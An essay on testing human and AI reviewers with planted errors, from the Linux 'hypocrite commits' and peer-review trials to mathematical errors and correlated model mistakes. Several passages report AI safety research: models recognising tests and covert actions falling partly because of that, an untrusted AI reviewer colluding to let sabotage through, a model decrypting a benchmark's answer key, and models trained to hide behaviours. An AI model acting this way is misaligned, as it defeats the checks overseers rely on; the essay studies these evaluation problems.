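In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested the volunteers and company employees who maintain the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Anyone can email the maintainers a proposed change, called a patch. Using false identities, Wu and Lu sent a few small patches that appeared to fix minor bugs but would have created security vulnerabilities. They called these patches "hypocrite commits" and described three in their paper.

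Eight months later, in April 2021, another Minnesota researcher sent patches that seemed useless to the maintainers. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, thought they were another experiment. The researcher said they came from a new bug-finding tool. Kroah-Hartman wrote that the community "does not appreciate being experimented on" and banned all contributions from the university.

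Wu and Lu said in their defence that they had tested a process, not individual people. They said that as soon as anyone approved a patch, and before it could enter the kernel, they told the maintainers about the flaw and supplied a correct version. The university's ethics board had decided that the work was not research on human subjects. In an open letter, they apologised and explained that they had not asked for permission because the maintainers would then have been watching for the patches. They also withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had accepted.

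The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board reported that maintainers had caught or ignored every invalid patch. This is reassuring, but three patches are too few to estimate recall well. Even if reviewers caught all three, the 95% interval for their recall would run from 29% to 100%. Kernel developers also rechecked 435 earlier contributions from the university. They found 349 that were correct and 39 that needed repair, which looked like ordinary mistakes. The small test therefore led to far more reviewing work than the patches themselves had required.

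### Asking first, telling afterwards

Asking reviewers for agreement long before the test partly solves the Minnesota researchers' dilemma. Science News reports that the orthopaedic referees who received the positive or no-difference manuscript had been told that a test might come within a year and could refuse to take part. Nothing on the manuscript revealed that it was the test. A referee who knows that one of the next dozen manuscripts may be fake has equal reason to be careful with all of them, so any extra care should show up in ordinary reviews too.

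Sources differ on how the 119 referees in the later orthopaedic trial agreed to take part. The Publication Plan's *Does author prestige influence peer review?* (2016) states that they had consented beforehand. According to Medical Xpress (2016), the journal told potential referees about the study and allowed them to opt out. The trial's registry entry, reproduced by MedPath, excludes only people who opted out, so a referee who never read the notice would have counted as willing.

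Requiring reviewers to opt in would be fairer, but it would change who takes the test. The *BMJ* training trial required active consent, and fewer than half of the referees assessed were eligible and agreed to take part. People who volunteer to have their reviews marked may be more careful than those who don't.

Journals differ in how much they disclose about their research on peer review. The *BMJ* tells all authors and invited referees that it studies its own peer review and that they may opt out, according to *Effectiveness of the researcher-led “Peerspectives” peer review training course on review quality*. *BMJ Open* told authors that their manuscripts might enter a study, but did not mention the particular trial described in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* hid its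 study at *PLOS ONE* from authors, editors and referees. If an author asked why the journal was handling a manuscript differently, staff were to say that editors varied in how hard they tried to improve reviews. None of these studies planted an error, but a planted-error test could use any of these three approaches to disclosure.

Testers can also tell reviewers the truth immediately after they respond, as airport software does after each fictitious threat. This is harder when a test lasts for months. In the later orthopaedic trial, one fabricated manuscript went out to referees from June 2014 to August 2015, and a referee who learned the truth in the first month could have warned colleagues. A tester can instead write to everyone after the last report arrives, but this leaves some people deceived for a year.

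The planted item must also be removed before it does harm. Airport software removes its picture automatically, but a false manuscript or patch needs somebody inside the organisation who can stop it. The orthopaedic tests had such a person because Seth Leopold, who led the first test, was an associate editor at one of the journals. None of the Linux maintainers had that role, so safety depended on the researchers sending a correction in time.

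### Can AI reviewers tell that they are being tested?

The objections about time and consent mostly don't apply to AI critics, though models' interests are debated. But an AI critic may still behave differently when it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling them apart, compared with 0.92 for people.

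Recognising a test can also change what a model does. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained the model o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), they reported that the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across their test scenarios. But the trained model also remarked more often in its written reasoning that it was probably being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers added such remarks to the reasoning and more common when they removed them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model noticing the test.

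Anthropic found something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to such suspicions, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some tests.

These studies are about misconduct, where a model that recognizes a test has an obvious way to look good. In an ordinary review, the model should report errors whether or not anyone is checking. Recognizing a test is more likely to affect how readily it criticizes the paper, because a planted error guarantees that there is at least one to find, while a journal submission may have none. Xi and colleagues' instruction to look for errors has some of the same effect.

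A tester could measure the effect of a warning by giving a model the same altered papers and clean copies twice, once with an ordinary request for a review and once with a warning that some papers contain planted errors. If the warning raises recall and false alarms together but leaves d′ unchanged, the model has only lowered its threshold for reporting an error. If d′ also rises, the model was not using its full ability in the ordinary review, and an editor would benefit from including the warning every time.

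Whether reviewers can recognize planted errors matters more when they might miss errors on purpose. *AI Control* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2023) considers using a powerful model to check code written by another copy of itself, when neither copy can be trusted. The reviewing copy might deliberately let sabotage through. A company could plant sabotage to see whether the reviewer reports it, but this works only if the reviewer cannot tell the planted sabotage from the other copy's. Otherwise, the reviewer would report every planted case and let the real ones through.

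### When the test leaks

Planted-error tests can leak in more ways than most tests. Teo and colleagues pointed out that a reviewer could find the public original online. A language model may also have read that original during training.

If the altered copies and the answer key are public too, they may end up in the training data of later models. Suppose a model would find 60% of 100 planted errors by reading, but remembers 20 of the answers. It will score about 68%, and the score alone won't show that the extra eight points came from memory. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang et al., 2024) looked for this effect using new problems written to match a popular public test. Some models did several points worse on the new problems, while the leading ones did about equally well on both sets.

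Encrypting a test's answer key does not always keep an AI from reading it. In 2026 Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. BrowseComp's makers had published the answers in encrypted form. In nine cases, the model came across leaked answers while searching. In two others, it guessed that it was taking a test, worked out which one, and decrypted the answer key. An AI reviewer that can use the internet and run code could do the same to a planted-error test.

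Testers can keep the planted errors secret but publish the method for making them, so that others can judge it. Developers can then use that method to make thousands of similar errors for training. Their model may get better at finding errors of that kind, but its score will overstate its ability to find other kinds, as CriticGPT's results on planted bugs did.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Nobody outside the team can check a hidden answer key, and Nguyen and colleagues' hand check suggests that such keys contain mistakes. The investigators in the later orthopaedic trial chose not to register it in advance. A public entry could have alerted referees, but readers use such entries to check whether researchers changed their main measure after seeing the results.

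Automated planting makes a compromise fairly easy. A tester can score reviewers on a hidden set, publish that set with its answer key afterward, and plant new errors in newer papers for the next round. The new errors may be easier or harder than the old ones, so the tester would have to run some of the same reviewers on both sets before comparing scores from different years.

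## Which errors cannot be planted?

Testers cannot plant an error that nobody yet recognises as an error. They also struggle to plant flaws that experts dispute, and they learn little from planting invented data, because competently invented data look like a real result. Testers can easily plant omissions by deleting text, but they can delete only what the authors wrote, and reviewers are bad at noticing omissions. Some mathematical errors that fooled experts for years were of familiar kinds, but no tester could have planted those particular errors before somebody found them.

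### What a planter needs

To plant an error, a tester has to think of it, put it somewhere in the work, and be sure the result is wrong. Changing 4 mmHg to 8 mmHg in the abstract of the drug manuscript meets all three conditions.

Testers can plant a bug without inventing it, either by undoing an old fix or by keeping the bugs a model makes while writing ordinary code. But someone still has to recognise the bug, usually through a failing test, and a test can only catch a bug in behaviour that its writer thought to check. If nobody wrote a test for speed, testers will count a change that slows the program as correct.

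An error is difficult to plant when it isn't confined to one part of a paper. If a study asks the wrong question, the mistake affects its design, statistics and conclusion. A tester can write a whole manuscript around such a flaw, as Baxt and colleagues did with their invented trial, but has no clean copy unless they also write a sound version.

The strictest condition is that testers must be certain that what they plant is an error, which excludes every undiscovered error and every claim that experts still dispute. Someone who swaps two numbers knows that the result is wrong even if they would never have noticed the swap as a reader, so testers can plant errors that they couldn't detect themselves. This is how GPT 5 could write errors that a fresh copy of GPT 5 failed to find. But testers can't plant errors that they wouldn't recognise even if someone pointed them out.

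### Missing sentences

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 language models a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, lists of numbers and proposed code changes. The task needs no expertise, and a simple file-comparison program could do it. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71%, and no model got above 40% on the code changes. The researchers used F1 because a model could get perfect recall by copying out the whole document.

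They also gave three of the models documents with extra lines inserted, taken from Harry Potter.

| Model and task | Poems | Code changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, removed lines | 74% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, removed lines | 30% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, removed lines | 33% | 29% |
| All three models, inserted lines | about 99.5% | at least 86% |

This difference is partly due to the choice of insertions, because a line of Harry Potter in code is much more conspicuous than a wrong number in a results section. But another experiment suggests that missing text is itself hard for models to detect. When Fu and colleagues put a marker wherever they had removed a line, scores rose by 35.7% on average. They suspect that the attention mechanism, which lets a model use relevant parts of a text, has nothing to act on where a line is missing. These models date from the first half of 2025,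 and newer ones may do better.

Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, as is usual in a manuscript. Reviewing a manuscript is also harder because there is no original to compare it with, so the reviewer has to know what the authors should have written. A list of required items can help, much as the markers did, and as the software did for the junior researchers in Chauvin's study.

Deletion reproduces only some natural omissions. If the researchers in the drug trial never asked whether patients were taking other medicines, there is no sentence about it to delete, and the clean copy has the same gap. Deleting the sentence on randomisation also doesn't change how the trial was run. When authors leave that sentence out themselves, it may be because doctors chose who got the drug. A referee should ask how patients were assigned to treatment in both cases, so the planted omission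 is a fair test of whether referees ask, but not of whether they would recognise a badly run trial from the answer.

### Flaws that experts dispute

Suppose the drug manuscript claims that the drug improves patients' quality of life, but its questionnaire asks only about sleep and energy. Some experts would call the measure invalid, and others would call it imperfect but normal for the field. A tester who wanted to plant this flaw would have to rewrite the aim, the methods and the conclusion, and then justify counting it as an error to the experts who consider it normal.

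Litvak's list of error types includes construct validity, which is whether a measure captures what it is supposed to. But he deleted the explanation of a measure, and a reviewer can object to the omission without judging whether the measure is good.

A tester could instead ask a panel of experts and plant only the flaws that nearly all of them accept. The answer key would be defensible, but it would again leave out the disputed flaws. Giving credit in proportion to how many experts accept a flaw would include them, but the score would measure agreement with the panel. Referees agree so little about ordinary manuscripts that a reviewer might score low only because their opinions differ from the panel's.

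### Invented data

Fabricated data meets all three conditions, and testers have planted a lot of it. Every patient in the propranolol manuscript was invented, as was every patient in the antibiotics trial that Emerson's team sent to orthopaedic referees. The testers scored the referees on other faults, which was fair because a manuscript may contain nothing that distinguishes an invented patient from a real one.

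If a tester counted invented data as a planted error, the score would depend on how clumsily they had invented it. Impossible percentages would test whether reviewers check arithmetic. If the data contained no such slips, a reviewer could flag the data only by being suspicious of real data too.

Horbach and Halffman write in *The ability of different peer review procedures to flag problematic publications* (2018) that editors and publishers have long maintained that ordinary peer review was never meant to detect fraud, and that it uncovered very few of the widely reported cases of misconduct. Nobody knows how many cases it misses. Retractions cover only the cases that somebody noticed and an editor acted on, and about a quarter of retractions involve honest error rather than misconduct.

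### Kempe's proof

In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two countries that share a border have the same colour. He supposed that some map needed five colours and considered the smallest such map. Every map has a country with at most five neighbours. If we remove that country, four colours are enough for the rest, and the problem is to find a colour for the country when we put it back.

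If a country's neighbours use only three colours, the fourth is free. If they use all four, Kempe tried to free one by finding a chain of countries that alternate between two colours, say red and green, and swapping those colours along the whole chain. This always works for a country with four neighbours. For a country with five, he sometimes made two swaps at once. Each swap is valid on its own, but the mathematician Robin Wilson explains that doing both together is not always valid. The chains can interfere, so that one swap turns a yellow country red while the other turns the green country next to it red.

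Percy Heawood found the mistake in Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem 11 years after its publication, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). Another proof of the theorem, which Peter Guthrie Tait published in 1880, also went unchallenged for 11 years before a mathematician found it was wrong. Kempe's error wasn't especially obscure, since mathematicians now know of a map with only nine countries on which his method can fail. But the theorem is true, so nobody could have found a map that needed five colours and become suspicious. *How false is Kempe's proof of the Four Color Theorem?* (Gethner, Kallichanda and colleagues, 2009) studies his argument as a method for colouring maps and notes that it sometimes gives a correct result, so a reader who tried it on a few maps might have been reassured.

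A tester in 1879 could have planted an error like Kempe's in another proof by combining two steps that are each valid alone but not together. But planting Kempe's own error would have required knowing that the double swap fails, and anyone who knew that would already have found the mistake. There was also no correct proof to alter until 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four color theorem by using a computer to check more than 1,800 cases.

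### A theorem that was false

The main theorem of Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky's 1991 paper was that a certain algebraic system could describe all shapes, treating two shapes as the same if one can be stretched or bent into the other. The system consists of points, paths between points, paths between those paths, and so on, with strict rules for combining them. In 1998, Carlos Simpson showed in *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids* that the theorem was false, because no such system can describe even the first three levels of this structure for the surface of a sphere.

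In an account published by his employer, the Institute for Advanced Study, Voevodsky wrote that he had remained sure of the theorem until the autumn of 2013. He and Kapranov had considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it didn't apply. Simpson couldn't say where their mistake was, so it was unclear whether the paper or the counterexample was wrong. Other researchers stopped using the theorem, but nobody challenged the two of them.

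By 2017, mathematicians largely accepted that Simpson was right, but *Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category* (2017) describes the location of the mistake as still unclear. *Regular polygraphs and the Simpson conjecture* (2018) traces the main problem to pasting diagrams, which show how the paths fit together and can be much more complicated than the two authors had realised. *Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories* (2020) identifies a single faulty sentence in the proof of one lemma and gives a counterexample to it.

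The authors had thought of something like the objection, but evidently they and their readers lacked certainty. Even after 1998, a tester who trusted Simpson could not have written an answer key listing the faulty passages, as Xi and colleagues did. That became possible almost 30 years after the paper appeared.

Voevodsky also described an error that a tester could have imitated more easily. Several groups of mathematicians studied another of his papers in seminars from 1993 onwards, and none noticed that the proof of a key lemma was wrong. He found the mistake himself in 1999–2000, while giving lectures at which his colleague Pierre Deligne checked every step. Voevodsky thought that people rarely check a difficult technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it "looks similar to arguments known to be correct". If so, these readers missed the error because they didn't look closely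 enough, and a tester could measure how often that happens by planting a false lemma in a respected author's manuscript.

### Does a test have to cover everything?

The best defence of planted-error tests is that they need to cover skills, not every possible error. For example, reviewers of proofs, programs and hospital procedures all need to check whether two safe steps are still safe together, and a reviewer who has learned to do this in one field may do it in another. Careful checking also uncovered Voevodsky's faulty lemma. The CriticGPT results provide some support for this view, since training on planted bugs also appeared to help critics find natural ones.

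Testers can also reuse past errors once someone understands them. Soon after Spencer Bloch published an influential paper in 1986, Andrei Suslin found a mistake in the proof of its first lemma. According to Voevodsky, the repair replaced one paragraph with 30 pages of complicated argument. A tester can now put the original paragraph back in place of those 30 pages, which makes a far more realistic error than changing a sign.

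But this defence assumes that skill at finding one kind of error carries over to another, and in AbsenceBench it didn't. GPT-4.1 mini found nearly all the lines inserted into poems but did badly at finding deleted ones. A test with only insertions would have made it look almost perfect. Famous errors also make poor tests of language models, which have probably read about Kempe's mistake many times and could report it without checking the proof.

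### When the planter and the reviewer think alike

The case for planted errors is weakest when the planter and the reviewer share a blind spot. If neither recognises a kind of error, the planter won't include it and the reviewer loses no points for missing it. For example, suppose a set of papers has 100 natural errors, 80 of them of kinds the planter would think of. Reviewer A finds 70% of those 80 and none of the other 20. Reviewer B finds 60% of the 80 and half of the other 20. The test will rank A above B, by 70% to 60%, although B finds 58 natural errors and A finds 56.

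Language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers that 71 models gave to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

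People also make mistakes similar to one another's, but apparently less often than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models from different companies on 568 forecasting questions. Among human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

Mistakes in the answer key could also make models appear to share errors, since two models that both answer correctly would both be marked wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in a test of rough numerical estimates. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%, so a faulty key was not the main cause.

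These studies all test question answering, and reviewing may be different. The planted errors that different AI reviewers caught overlapped only partly, and pooling their reviews helped. But planted errors can't reveal a blind spot that the reviewers share with whoever planted the errors.

An LLM judge can further narrow the range of errors in a test. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. In planted-error tests, a second model often checks whether an inserted error is really an error. It may reject a valid one for the same reason, which would leave only errors that models easily recognise.

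Litvak created his planted errors with Claude, and three of the eleven systems he tested were Claude models, which did no better than the others. He also drew his list of error types from existing checklists, which made him less dependent on Claude's ideas. But an error that neither he nor Claude thought of, and that the checklists did not include, would not have affected any system's score.

### Partial remedies

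One remedy is to use errors that somebody discovered after a model's training data ended. No planter chose them, and the training data can't include their discovery. But the supply is small because each new model needs newer discoveries, and it includes only errors that somebody found. Part of the answer may also have been public before the training data ended. Training data up to 2019 could have included Simpson's finding that Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem was false, which is a strong hint that the proof contains a mistake, even if it doesn't identify the sentence.

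Another option is to recruit several planters who work independently and choose their own kinds of flaws. A statistician and a nurse would probably plant different ones in the drug manuscript. Using models from different companies is a poor substitute because it removes little of the overlap. In Kim and colleagues' data, sharing a developer raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by only 2 percentage points in the set of 71 models and 7 points in another set of 349. Independent planters also make the key harder to check, because each flaw may need a different expert to confirm it.

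A third approach is to pay people to find natural errors. Elson, Hussey and colleagues argue in *ERЯOR* that most errors in published work are found by chance and that scientists have little incentive to look for them. Their project, ERROR, copies the "bug bounties" that technology companies pay for reports of security flaws. According to *Pandora's Box* (2024), a news column in a psychiatry journal, the idea followed the discovery of errors in an influential 2010 economics paper that had supported cuts in government spending. A PhD student found them three years later when he tried to reproduce the results. The paper's authors admitted the errors but stood by their conclusions.

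ERROR pays reviewers to check the code, statistics and references of highly cited psychology papers, with larger bonuses for larger errors. It also pays authors to answer questions and share data, and pays them more if the reviewers find only minor errors or none. Reviewers who have the data and code can catch mistakes that can't be seen in the paper alone. They might also catch some fabrication, but authors have to agree to take part, and those who invented their data have good reason to refuse.

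The project started slowly, with one review finished and 12 under way according to an early report in The Transmitter. By late 2024, few authors had agreed to take part, and some possible reviewers, many of them early in their careers, were wary of offending senior academics. Like any search for natural errors, ERROR can't measure recall, but it could turn up kinds of error that testers hadn't thought of and could then plant elsewhere.

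Finally, AI researchers have begun to plant flaws in whole models and ask auditors to find them. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 language models trained to have hidden behaviours, some subtle and others obvious, and not to confess to them. An AI agent investigates each model with a set of auditing tools. A hidden behaviour has no single location, so these exercises show that a tester can use training to plant a flaw that affects a whole system.

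The agent's success varied greatly with the method of planting. It did better on models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents than on models that had learned it from examples of the behaviour, and stronger training against confession made the audits harder. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help the agent. A behaviour that arose by accident in ordinary training might be easier or harder to find than the planted ones. The developers also had to think of each behaviour before they could train a model to have it.
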